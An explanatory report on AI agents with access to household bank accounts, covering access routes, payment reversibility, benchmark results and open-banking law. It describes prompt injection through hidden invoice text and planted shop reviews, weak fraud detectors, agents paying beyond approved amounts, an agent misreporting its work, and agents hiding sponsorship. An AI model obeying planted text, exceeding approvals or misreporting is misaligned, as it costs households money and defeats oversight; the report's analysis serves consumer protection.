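# Fiduciary and consumer-protection standards for AI agents with access to household bank accounts

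## How an AI agent gets into a household bank account

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for a person. In household finance, these tasks range from sorting last month's spending to paying the electricity bill and moving savings. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a market study for the US research group FinRegLab, describes systems that pursue a high-level goal and may need little from a person after the first instruction. A standing order, which banks have long offered, repeats a payment whose payee, amount and schedule the customer set in advance. An agent told to "pay the bills when they come in" works out the payee, amount and date from whatever arrives, so a different email can produce a different payment. Quick and colleagues note that companies also use the word "agent" loosely for chatbots that give advice but cannot act. In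 this report, "agent" alone means the software, and "human agent" means a person whom the law lets act for another, such as the holder of a power of attorney.

AI agents with some access to money reached a mass market in the United States in 2026. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September, and it topped the App Store rankings in ten days, according to PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* (2026). In October, US banks detected unvetted agents accessing customers' accounts, as Hale reported in *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (2026).

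### One bill, from instruction to settlement

Suppose a household with a joint account tells an AI agent to pay a $240 electricity bill. The agent provider is the company that supplies the agent and often runs it on its own computers. The account-holding bank keeps the household's money, and the electricity company, the payee, has its own bank. Two other parties are involved only on some routes. A data aggregator connects apps to many banks so that each app doesn't have to build its own links; Plaid, a US aggregator, connects to more than 12,000 institutions. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between a shop's bank and the bank that issued the customer's card.

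The electricity bill arrives by email, and the agent extracts the payee, the amount and the due date. The provider's software then compares the planned payment with the mandate, the recorded instruction that sets what the agent may do with the customer's money and within what limits. In Muse, a separate program called Sentinel does this check and allows the action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The agent then submits the order to the bank. The bank checks the order's login or access token and the account balance, runs its own fraud filters, and debits the account. A payment system carries the message to the payee's bank, which credits the electricity company. The two banks settle what they owe each other within seconds on some systems and a day or more later on others.

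The account-holding bank receives a payment order only after the agent has read the bill and the provider has checked the mandate. An ordinary payment order includes the payee and the amount, but not what the household asked for.

### The routes in

An agent gets the broadest access through the customer's own login. It uses the bank's website in a browser and can in principle do whatever the customer could do there, including reading statements, paying bills, adding payees and sending transfers. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT works in a browser on a remote computer and pauses at a login page to show a form, where the customer types in the username, the password and any security code. These go straight to the remote browser without the model seeing them, and OpenAI does not store the username or password. The browser stays signed in for later tasks until the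 session expires or the customer clears the site's data. As Notebookcheck put it, "The password is not the problem". 1Password, which makes a password manager, offers something similar for Anthropic's Claude. The customer approves each release of a login, 1Password fills it in while the agent is not reading the page, and the temporary copy disappears within nine hours. 1Password concedes that these protections do not cover what Claude does once it is inside the account.

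This route leaves the bank with a poor record. Software that uses the customer's phone, internet address and login looks to the bank like the customer, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, told a conference that he had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank's systems would flag them as anything but him. In Digital Transactions (2026), Faulkner, who works with banks, also says they cannot reliably tell a customer from an agent acting for one. An agent with access to the customer's email or texts may even get through the security-code step, according to Akoya (2026), which has an interest in saying so because it sells a rival way of connecting. A browser on a remote computer should be easier to spot because the device is not the customer's,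 and OpenAI acknowledges that some websites block its browser. If the agent gets through, the bank's log shows a customer's session, and other companies hold the fuller history. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises users an audit trail of everything the agent has done and plans to do, and 1Password logs each login it releases.

An agent with read-only access through an aggregator can do far less. The customer signs in through Plaid and chooses which accounts to connect, and Plaid passes the data on. Muse's finance feature can receive balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage information this way, as McGuirk wrote in *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse* (2026). ChatGPT has a similar feature, which cannot move money, pay bills, make trades, or open or close accounts, according to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*. The agent can point out that a bill is due or that savings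 earn too little, but a person has to make any payment. Where the bank offers a proper data interface, the bank and the customer can both see who has access, when the customer consented and when the consent expires, and both can revoke it. This is Akoya's selling point, and it is hard to fault. After the customer disconnects, OpenAI deletes the synced account data within 30 days, but details from past conversations remain until the customer deletes those too.

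Payment initiation means starting a payment from a customer's account through another firm. The bank provides an interface for software, and the customer grants the agent a token with stated permissions instead of a password. Meow's *AI Agent Banking Security* describes a US service for business accounts in which each agent has its own credential, with separate permissions to read and to transfer. If a firm has one agent that pays suppliers, another that sends bills and a third that only keeps the books, a thief who captures the first gets only that agent's permissions. Meow tells developers that the owner can list the connected assistants and revoke any of them immediately. Separate credentials also let the bank's log show which agent sent an order, which isn't possible when an agent uses the customer's login. The nearest equivalent for households is open banking, meaning rules or arrangements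 that let customers direct a bank to share account data with another firm or accept payment orders from it.

A card lets an agent pay without entering the bank account. Muse does this through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. At more than a million businesses that accept Link, Muse checks out with a payment method the customer has saved in the wallet. Elsewhere, Link issues a virtual card number that works once, for the approved purchase. The customer approves the total in the chat every time, and Muse never receives the real card details. Each purchase leaves an ordinary card record of merchant, amount and date, while the approval is stored separately in the chat. Mastercard's Agent Pay also lets approved agents make card payments. An agent can use a card number to buy things but not to move savings to another bank. If the underlying card is a debit card, though, the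 money still comes out of the household's account.

The household can also open a separate account and put in only what the agent may spend. American Banker reported that Robinhood, a US brokerage, offers such accounts with hard spending limits and a button that shuts the agent off. If the account holds $500, the agent can lose at most $500, whatever mistakes it makes. If nobody else uses the account, the statement also serves as a record of the agent's payments.

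An agent provided by the bank itself needs no separate connection to the account. Visa sells banks an assistant that runs inside their own app and can answer questions about spending, lock a card or set an alert. Mercury, which provides accounts to businesses, has an agent that looks up past payees and prepares payments, which the user approves before any money moves. One company then holds both the conversation and the payment record, which should make it easier to reconstruct what happened in a dispute. All other arrangements use an outside agent, run by a company other than the bank that holds the account. In October 2026, Citigroup and Bank of America joined JPMorgan Chase in restricting outside agents (Albu, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, 2026).

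### What the products allow in late 2026

A single product can use several routes at once. Muse reads accounts through Plaid, pays through Link and has its own browser, where it can use logins the customer has stored. Connecting a bank through Plaid shares the household's account information. Typing the bank password into Muse's browser as well gives Muse much more access, and the difference may not be obvious to someone chatting with one assistant.

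Meta promises that Muse will check with the user before sensitive actions such as purchases. Users can grant permission to read and permission to act separately, and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. Meta's executives told Axios that constant requests can lead people to approve by reflex, so Muse can go ahead with lower-risk tasks once the user has authorised them.

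In 2025, OpenAI trained its ChatGPT agent to refuse bank transfers, according to Quick and colleagues, but the current instructions for its cloud browser list payments among the actions the customer must confirm in the chat. ChatGPT may still restrict some actions. Anthropic's stricter *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* bars its browser agent from purchases and financial transactions whatever permissions the user has chosen, and *Using Claude in Chrome Safely* adds that Claude asks permission before opening a financial site. These are the companies' accounts of how their products should behave, and OpenAI cautions that its safeguards do not remove every risk.

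### Why a transfer is harder to undo than a card payment

A card payment starts with the payee. The shop's bank sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card, which approves it in seconds and pays later. The network's rules bind both banks and let the cardholder dispute a charge. The issuing bank then reverses the charge (a chargeback), and the shop or its bank bears the loss unless the shop can show that the charge was valid. Because the shop wants to keep accepting cards, the banks can still recover money from it.

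In an account-to-account transfer, the payer's bank pushes money to an account number. Once the payee's bank has credited it, the sending bank usually has to ask for it back, and the payee may refuse or may have emptied the account. American Banker's *JPMorganChase, Wells Fargo, Capital One issue scam warnings* reports that banks warn customers that money sent to a scammer by wire or by Zelle, the US banks' instant payment service, often cannot be recovered. According to Digital Transactions, Zelle's speed and irreversibility led to years of dispute among banks, regulators and customers over who was responsible. Whether the money is returned depends largely on the payee. An electricity company, for example, will normally refund an overpayment or credit it to the next bill.

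In a direct debit, the payee pulls money from the payer's account, and the payer has a limited time to have an unauthorised debit returned. Even when a bank cannot retrieve a payment, it may still have to refund the customer from its own funds. This depends largely on whether the law treats the payment as authorised, meaning made with the customer's consent or authority.

### Four cases

Four hypothetical cases show how different rules treat the same loss. Each case is independent of the others and starts with a joint account holding $6,000.

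| Case | Leaves the account | Balance left | Household's loss if nobody makes it good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | $2,400 | $3,600 | $2,160 |
| Manipulation | $1,500 | $4,500 | $1,500 |
| Stolen access | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Conflict | $4,000 | $2,000 | $80 a year in interest |

In the mistake case, the agent pays the $240 electricity bill as $2,400. The payee is genuine and the household wanted the bill paid, so only the extra $2,160 is in dispute. The household will probably get that money back, but until then it has less in the account for other payments.

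In the manipulation case, an emailed invoice contains text a person would not notice, such as white letters on a white background. The agent treats the hidden text as an instruction and transfers $1,500 to a fraudster. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. No login has been stolen, and the bank receives the order from an agent that the household gave access to the account.

In the stolen-access case, thieves breach the agent provider and use the stored login to take $3,000, without any action by the agent. How much a breach exposes depends on what the provider keeps. Meta says Muse holds customers' credentials in secure storage on a cloud computer dedicated to each user. A provider that discards passwords may still hold active login sessions, which a thief may be able to use without the password.

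A conflict of interest can cost a household money without any error or theft. Suppose the provider earns commission from a savings account that pays 2%, and its agent moves $4,000 there when an account paying 4% was available. The household earns $80 a year instead of $160. Both rates are realistic enough. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, which found that the accounts agents might choose pay between 3.3% and 5%, against a national average of 0.1% on US checking accounts. At 0.1% the $4,000 would have earned $4, so the household is $76 a year better off than if it had done nothing, and it may never notice that it is $80 worse off than it should have been. A bank that supplies the agent has the opposite incentive, which is to leave the money where it is. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest,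 and paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year.

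## What tests and incidents show about agents handling money

Most of what researchers know about agents' errors with money comes from simulations, in which they give an agent a budget and a task and then check every payment. Real incidents are harder to count because a bank sees a payment order but not the instruction behind it, and a household may never notice a loss.

### The Agent Money Benchmark

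The most direct test is *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, November 2026), which gave 12 AI models a wallet and asked them to buy information for clients. Each model worked once through 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and 76 research questions that required live market data. The agents spent tiny amounts of real money in USDC, a digital token that tracks the dollar, and could not reverse a payment once it had settled. The researchers work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway that connected the agents to the models, so their employer has an interest in agents that buy things.

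Of the 80 payment tasks, 27 test calculation and accounting, 27 test whether an agent can get the data it needs within a budget, and 26 are adversarial, centring on a dishonest seller. In one task, the agent has to value three companies. It must find and pay sellers for the share prices and share counts, calculate the values and submit an expense report. During the task, a seller may quote more than its list price, deliver the wrong item or demand a second payment for something the agent has already bought. An agent can catch the overcharges by comparing each quote with the price list and checking its receipts.

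Fixed rules determine whether the agent passes by comparing the settled charges with the quotes, the deliveries and the expense report. A single duplicate charge of a tenth of a cent fails the whole task, even if the answer is right and there is money left in the budget. Such a small error matters because an agent that pays a tenth of a cent twice may also pay a $240 bill twice.

The best three models were Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, which each passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. Across all 12 models, 175 of 960 attempts failed, and 119 of those failures included a payment or budget error. Most failures came on the adversarial tasks, which involved dishonest sellers. The models passed 66% of these, compared with 94% of the budget tasks and 85% of the calculation tasks. GPT-6 Luna passed only 2 of the 26 adversarial tasks.

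Chen and colleagues recorded 141 cases in which an agent fell for a seller's trap, and 112 of these involved repeat charges or above-list prices. Sellers who quoted more than their list price got the money in 60 of 343 attempts, while those who asked for a second payment got it in 52 of 108.

Both errors resemble the mistake case because only the excess is in dispute. A refund is less likely, though, because a seller who charges twice on purpose will not return the money as an electricity company would.

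In the benchmark, estimated waste ranged from $21.00 to $70.80 per $100. Half the weight of that estimate comes from the research questions, and it includes the cost of running the model, so an incomplete answer counts as wasted money. Claude Fable 5.2 had the lowest waste, and $19.60 of its $21.00 came from research answers that missed points. The estimate therefore does not measure the share of a household's bill money that an agent would lose.

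### Why models from one family differed

The results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models varied widely within each company:

| Model | Payment tasks passed (of 80) | Adversarial tasks passed (of 26) | Cost per payment task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 25 | $1.43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 | 25 | $0.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72 | 20 | $1.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58 | 7 | $0.44 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 26 | $1.15 |
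| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78 | 26 | $0.26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 2 | $0.07 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each received nine demands to pay again for data they had already bought. Opus refused all nine and Sonnet paid all nine. In one published pair of attempts, both models had made 12 purchases at $0.001 each when a seller asked for a second payment for a filing sheet. Opus bought the sheet from another seller for $0.010 and passed. Sonnet paid the original seller another $0.001 and failed, although it spent $0.009 less than Opus in total. An agent that pays whenever a seller asks twice would soon cost the client more than that saving.

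Chen and colleagues did not test what caused the difference, but their results make some explanations unlikely. Sonnet passed every budget task and 24 of the 27 calculation tasks, so it could add up and keep to a limit. It was weak at acting on its own purchase record when a seller made a demand. A gap of nine out of nine against none out of nine is unlikely to be chance, even with a single attempt at each task. Cost explains part of the pattern, since Luna and Sonnet are the cheapest models tested in their families. But GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.26 a task and passed every adversarial task, while Claude Fable 5.1, the most expensive of the 12, failed six. That leaves differences in training or in the settings under which each model ran, and the published results are not enough to separate their effects.

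A model family's name is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will handle a household's money. An agent provider could switch to a cheaper Claude model without changing the product's name, and an agent that had refused every repeat charge could start paying them all.

### Mistakes that no seller provokes

The best scores in that benchmark come from short purchases worth cents. Some of the same models did much worse on longer banking work. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, with eight attempts at each task. The agents did the work of bank staff, such as paying suppliers, settling loans and correcting fees. They fully completed 34% to 55% of attempts, depending on the model and the type of task.

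In one task, the agents had to credit a customer for returned goods and collect the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, they deducted the fees from the credit and then charged them again separately, which usually left the customer $344.20 short. Opus made this error in five of its eight attempts, although it had refused every repeat charge in the other test. A seller's demand could have alerted it in that test, but here the agent created the duplicate itself, in two steps that each looked reasonable.

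The closest example of a mistaken payment comes from a task on equipment financing. In five of eight attempts, Opus paid two suppliers their full outstanding balances instead of the instalments then due, a total of $32,800 rather than $11,480. A household's agent could make the same error with a credit card statement, which shows both a full balance and a minimum payment.

Agents also did not always follow approval steps. Rupawalla audited nine tasks in which the agent needed permission for a specific amount. Agents broke that condition in 41 of the 255 attempts in which they made a payment, and in 31 of those they had no prior approval. In one attempt, Gemini read that its request for a higher amount was still pending but transferred $51,800 anyway, with permission for only $43,650. Grok never broke the condition. These lapses matter for households that rely on an agent to ask first, although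 a bank-enforced limit outside the model could have stopped the overpayments.

A successful trial run is weak evidence of reliability. Grok succeeded at least once on 22 of the 25 tasks that involved a conversation with a simulated colleague, but it did not succeed in all eight attempts at any of them. Rupawalla concludes that agents should not yet do financial work unsupervised. Agents would probably succeed more often with an electricity bill, which is simpler than settling a truck loan. The kinds of error are more likely than the success rates to be similar, because bills also contain several amounts and agents handle them in several steps.

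### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Dishonest sellers in these tests mostly asked for too much money or sent the wrong goods. Attackers can also manipulate agents by planting instructions in the text they read. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, tested such attacks in a working mock-up of an online shop. They put instructions only where an ordinary reviewer or seller could, in reviews, ratings and product details. They ran two browser agents, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The planted text achieved the attacker's aim in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model.

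Some of the attacks targeted the shopper by causing unwanted purchases, altering orders or leaking personal and payment details. These worked in about half of the runs, and the agent usually finished the shopper's errand as well. In the manipulation case, an agent could likewise pay the real electricity bill, send $1,500 to the fraudster and correctly report that it had paid the bill.

Both models date from 2025, so the rates cannot show how often GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would fall for the same text. A clean record against overcharging sellers cannot show that either. The experiment does show that an attacker needs little access. Writing a product review was enough, and emailing an invoice is no harder.

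Monitoring software catches only some of these attacks. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tested a set of fraud detectors on simulated payment sessions. The detectors flagged 38% of the sessions in which an agent had obeyed planted instructions, at a setting that also flagged 6.5% of honest sessions. The sample was only 40 sessions, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

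### Agents that favour a seller

According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), shopping agents tend to avoid items labelled "Sponsored" and to favour items that the platform endorses. *Ads for Agents* (2026), which reviews the experiments so far, reports that the aversion to sponsored items weakens when the agent is told in its standing instructions that it works for the booking platform. Models instructed to put sponsors first do favour them, and can hide the sponsorship from the user.

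This is directly relevant to the conflict case, because the provider writes the standing instructions and the household doesn't see them. A provider that earns commission on the 2% account would not need to train a biased model, since one sentence telling the agent to prefer partner banks might be enough.

People are easy to steer as well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book from a selection that included sponsored titles. When a chatbot actively promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% of participants picked one, compared with about 22% of those who used an ordinary search page. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal that it was persuading, the share fell to 40.7%, still almost twice the search figure.

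The experiments have not shown that these buyers were worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) found that participants in the persuasion group were not significantly more willing than others to give up their book for $1. Someone who is talked into a novel may enjoy it. Harm is easier to judge with savings accounts, because two accounts with the same protection and access differ mainly in the interest they pay.

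*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how much a single sentence from a seller, such as a "best-seller" claim, influences an agent by finding the price difference that would have the same effect. It does the same for the order in which a platform lists options. Applied to savings, the method could show how much interest an agent would give up for a well-described account.

Users can counter some of this bias. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short extra request removed the preference for sponsored products in all 12 models tested, except where the sponsored product was harmful. The household in the conflict case could have asked for a table of savings rates, but it would have needed to suspect that there was something to compare.

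### What US banks found in customers' accounts

The October 2026 reports of unvetted agents in bank accounts come from Axios. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, relies mainly on unnamed people at or close to the banks, who said Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and others were racing to contain the risk. Some of these banks had detected outside agents inside accounts, and some had tracked agents contacting their call centres. Generally, the customer had given the agent a username and password, which breaks most banks' rules even when the customer approves. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* quotes Mills as saying that shared logins explain "a lot of cases".

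The more alarming claim is that some agents tried to take actions that appeared independent of their users' instructions. The banks inferred this independence from the actions they saw, but Mills reports that many banks cannot tell whether an agent's activity follows a customer's wishes. An unexpected transfer might come from a broad instruction the customer gave weeks earlier, an error (as in the mistake case), planted text (as in the manipulation case), or a thief. Axios's sources said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, but the bank said it had not seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

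Mills's report shows that agents are getting into accounts, but not how often they do harm, because it doesn't give the number of accounts or the amount lost. In a narrower statement, a JPMorgan spokesperson told Fortune that the bank refuses access when it detects an outside agent using customers' credentials (Hong, 2026, *"You don't want rogue agents"*). The incidents Hong gives as background to the bank's talk of "rogue agents" involved a Medicare statistics service and a government health data portal, not bank accounts.

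The incident in the same article that is closest to the stolen-access case is a crime in which thieves used AI agents to break into organisations. According to a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, three open-source agents allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. An agent provider that keeps customers' logins or open bank sessions would be an obvious target for the same method. None of these reports describes thieves emptying household accounts through a breached provider.

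### Long use, real households and unnoticed losses

Most of these tests last for one task, but a household might leave an agent in charge of its bills for years. In the longest relevant simulation, *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 models each ran an online shop for a simulated year, five times, in a market where about a quarter of the suppliers were fraudulent. All 18 models paid fraudsters, whose share of the models' spending ranged from 0.12% to 20%. Seventeen of the models made a larger share of their deals with fraudulent suppliers late in the year than early on.

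The agents often went back to suppliers who had cheated them. Of 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved an item and supplier that the agent had dealt with at least twice. The software discarded the oldest parts of the agent's working record as it filled up, and agents rarely used their option to save permanent notes. They also weren't told which supplier had sent a bad batch, so the loss showed up only as a lower balance. Newer models have since outperformed these, and buying stock differs from paying bills, but a household agent that loses its record of last month's invoice could pay the same fraudulent supplier every month.

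None of these researchers gave an agent a real household's bank account. Real households give vague instructions, change their minds and sometimes have two account holders who want different things. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave differently than it would with real money. In early runs of *Bank-World*, one agent described an email as "likely planted".

Srivastava and Paul's detectors caught 3% of simulated sessions in which genuine sellers delivered what they promised but charged 15% to 70% too much. In their data, about one in seven honest purchases also cost over 15% more than the quoted price, so a filter strict enough to catch the overcharges would block many legitimate payments. Duplicate payments were far easier to find. The detectors caught 410 of 411 sessions in which an agent had paid twice with no fraudster involved.

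Srivastava and Paul also calculate that one human review costs 143 times the median payment in their data. That payment is $0.007, so a review costs about a dollar. Spending a dollar to check such a small payment is not worthwhile, but a dollar is less than half a percent of a $240 electricity bill, so the cost of checking is not the obstacle for most household bills.

Anyone checking an agent's work would have to look beyond the agent's own report of it. In one *Bank-World* attempt, the agent told a customer that the bank had released its claim on a truck, when the agent had only asked a colleague to release it. In 15 of 32 attempts at another task, the agent paid out exactly the right total but divided it wrongly among three partners, which a check of the total would have missed. Even a careful look at the bank statement would not reveal the problem in the conflict case, because the statement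 would show an ordinary transfer between the household's own accounts and interest paid as promised.

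## Open-banking rules and the right to let an agent in

An AI agent is of little use to a household if the bank refuses to deal with it. Whether the bank may refuse depends on the country and on whether the agent is reading account data or making payments. Banks in the European Union and the United Kingdom must let licensed firms read payment accounts, and start payments from them, when the customer agrees. Australian law gives customers a right to share their data, but for payments it provides only a framework. In the United States, the agency that wrote the data-sharing rule cannot enforce it, and no federal rule requires banks to accept payment orders from an outside agent.

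### What Section 1033 gives a customer

Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to electronic information about their financial products, with details set by Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rules. Consumers can request the information themselves or through "agents, trustees, or representatives" (Morrison Foerster, *On Reconsideration*, 2025). That wording predates AI agents and refers to people and companies who act for someone else, so the provider of an AI agent, not the software, would have to claim that status.

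The CFPB finished its rule in October 2024. It applies to credit cards and to accounts under Regulation E, the federal rules on electronic transfers, which cover ordinary checking and savings accounts. The CFPB started with these accounts because most consumer spending flows through them, according to *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026), from the law firm Ballard Spahr's blog, Consumer Finance Monitor. A bank must provide at least 24 months of transactions, the balance, the account's terms, upcoming bills and the details needed to start a payment. Banks with assets of $850 million or less are exempt. The rule doesn't cover mortgages or investments, so an agent such as Muse, which also reads those, would still depend on agreements between the aggregator and each institution for that data.

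The outside firm needs no licence. It must give the customer a disclosure that names the firm, the data it wants and the reason, promise to keep to the rule's limits, and get the customer's signature. An aggregator must make the same promises. The firm may collect, use and keep only what is reasonably necessary for the service the customer asked for, and targeted advertising, cross-selling and selling the data do not count as necessary. The permission lasts a year at most. If the customer does not renew it, the firm must stop collecting data and can keep the old data only where the service still requires it.

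These limits would stop a provider from using a household's balances to advertise partner banks when the household had asked only for help with bills. They would do much less in the conflict case. If the household asked the agent to find a savings account, using its data to recommend one would be part of the service, and a rule about data would not require the provider to recommend the account that pays 4%.

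A bank can refuse a firm access on risk-management grounds. The refusal has to relate to a specific risk the bank knows of, such as the firm's failure to show that its security is adequate, and the bank must apply the same standard to everyone. Refusing every AI agent because some are dangerous would be hard to justify under that test.

### Why a right to data is not a right to pay

For the $240 electricity bill, the 2024 rule would let the agent provider obtain the household's balance and its account and routing numbers. With those numbers and the household's authority, a company can pull $240 from the account through the ACH network, which carries most US direct debits. The bank would process that debit under the network's rules, as if the electricity company had sent it. Section 1033 does not let the provider instruct the bank to send $240 to the electricity company. Consumer Finance Monitor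 also notes that the statute covers only access to data. The CFPB added payment details to the list of data but left payments made with them to the existing payment rules.

So a bank could comply fully with the 2024 rule and still refuse every payment order an agent submitted.

### The fight over the rule

Banks sued as soon as the CFPB finished the rule, in a case named for Forcht Bank in Kentucky. The CFPB's new leadership, which took over in 2025, decided to rewrite the rule instead of defending it. The agency reopened the rule with a notice, *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), and requested comments on data security, privacy, who may act as a consumer's representative, and whether banks may charge for access.

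The compliance dates stayed in force during the rewrite, so the banks went back to court. They argued that they would spend heavily to meet deadlines for a rule that would never take effect, according to Ballard Spahr's *Judge delays effective dates of CFPB's open banking rule*. Judge Danny Reeves agreed and issued an injunction delaying the dates, the earliest of which was 30 June 2026. He also found that the CFPB had probably exceeded its authority. An appeal to the Sixth Circuit is on hold while the CFPB rewrites the rule.

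For AI agents, the most important question is who counts as a representative. JD Supra's *Glimmers Of Clarity Appear Amid Open Banking Disarray* considers the possibility that the CFPB will accept only companies with a "fiduciary-like" relationship to the consumer, meaning the company must put the consumer's interests first. An agent provider would then have to accept a duty of loyalty before it had a right to any data, and a provider that earned commission on the 2% account might lose that right.

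The 2024 rule's ban on fees has drawn more attention. Banks say the rule would make them build and maintain expensive interfaces without letting them recover the cost, Columbia Gorge News reports, and in the summer of 2025 JPMorgan sent aggregators such as Plaid a list of proposed charges. The CFPB is considering letting banks charge after they have answered a certain number of requests for free, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Under that scheme, agents could cost far more than earlier apps. A budgeting app that checks the balance once a day makes 30 requests a month, while an agent that checks every hour makes 720. Either the provider would pass the charge on to the household, or the agent would check less often and risk paying a bill from a balance that had already fallen. Experts consulted for *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) say that whichever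 side dislikes the final fee structure will probably sue.

The CFPB sent its proposal to the White House for review in the summer of 2026, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) reported on 6 August. Such reviews ordinarily take no more than 90 days, which would have ended by early November, but there was still no sign of a published proposal in early December. Publication would only open a public comment period, so a final rule cannot arrive before 2027.

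Until then, the rule remains on the books but the CFPB cannot enforce it. The injunction binds only the CFPB, and Consumer Finance Monitor suggests that state attorneys general might try to enforce the rule themselves. New York legislators have introduced two bills that would create a similar right under state law, cover every consumer financial product, ban access fees and carry penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Both were still in committee in June.

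The GUARD Financial Data Act, a bill in Congress, would protect aggregators that log in with a customer's password and copy the data, which is the method banks most want to end. The aggregator would have to explain the risks and offer an opt-out, and the bank could not block it if the customer did not opt out. The bill concerns data, so it would not require a bank to let an agent send money after logging in.

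### Licences in Europe and Australia

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, in force since 2018, covers payments directly and recognises two kinds of outside firm. An account information firm reads accounts and must register with a national regulator. A payment initiation firm submits payment orders to the bank on the customer's behalf and needs full authorisation, with at least €50,000 of capital and insurance against its liabilities. The bank must deal with both without requiring a contract. It must treat an order from a payment initiation firm like one from the customer, unless it has objective reasons not to. It can refuse a firm access only for justified and documented reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to the regulator.

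Even when the bank has a duty to accept an AI agent's order, the customer normally has to approve each payment with two separate checks, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The approval is tied to the amount and the payee, so in the mistake case someone in the household would see $2,400 on the screen before any money left, and in the manipulation case they would see an unfamiliar payee if they looked. An agent could pay bills unattended only if the payments fell under one of the directive's exceptions, which cover small payments, trusted payees and regular payments of the same amount.

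The directive applies to agent providers that initiate payments or provide account information, even if they call themselves software companies, because its exemption for technical suppliers excludes those services. A provider whose agent submits orders to banks therefore needs its own authorisation or an authorised partner, which would deal with the bank and answer to the regulator. The position is less clear for an agent that clicks through the bank's website in the customer's own browser. The provider could argue that the customer is making the payment and the agent is only a tool. A regulator could reply that the company is starting payments at the customer's request, which is close to the directive's definition, and that such firms must identify themselves to the bank. The regulator's argument seems stronger if the browser runs on the provider's computers instead, because the provider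 then operates the session.

The United Kingdom kept this system after leaving the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) authorises payment initiation firms and registers those that only read data, and a 2017 order from the competition regulator made the nine largest banks build a common interface. Every 90 days, customers reconfirm to the firm, rather than the bank, that they consent to data sharing. British banks also support recurring payments that a customer approves once, within set limits, which suits an agent better than having the customer approve every bill. Refund rules, which are separate from the access rules, determine who bears the loss after a payment through an outside firm.

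Australia's Consumer Data Right, which reached the largest banks in 2020, at first covered only data sharing. To receive account data from a bank, a firm must be accredited by the competition regulator or operate under a firm that is. A household's consent lasts up to 12 months. A 2024 law extended the system to "actions", which can include payments, but the government must open each type of action separately. An agent can still log in with a customer's password, outside the accredited system and without its protections.

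| | Reading account data | Starting a payment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No licence; the CFPB cannot enforce the 2024 rule, so access rests mainly on contracts | No general right to have the bank accept the order |
| European Union | Registered firm; bank must allow it | Authorised firm; bank must accept, customer normally approves each payment |
| United Kingdom | FCA-registered firm; bank must allow it | FCA-authorised firm; bank must accept, with some recurring payments approved once |
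| Australia | Accredited firm; bank must share | Law allows for it, one type of action at a time |

### The October 2026 restrictions

US law imposes no such duty, so American banks could refuse agents access, and in October 2026 several did. Albu reports that Citi does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or carry out transactions in its digital banking, although customers can still give certain open banking firms read-only access. Bank of America said on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access until it had worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. It wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and it is working with agent providers so that customers can trace what an agent has moved. JPMorgan will keep outside agents out until its own protective tools are ready. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that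 the brokerage Charles Schwab was also blocking Muse dozens of times a week.

The banks allowed agents to read account data but not to make payments, which is roughly the distinction Section 1033 draws. The payment restrictions would have been lawful under the 2024 rule even if the CFPB had been free to enforce the rule.

The banks cite fraud and liability as their reasons for blocking third-party agents. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) lists unauthorised transactions and security among their concerns. The liability problem is real, because a bank that cannot tell an agent's mistake from a theft does not know whether it owes a refund. In November some banks introduced terms that make customers liable for what their agents do.

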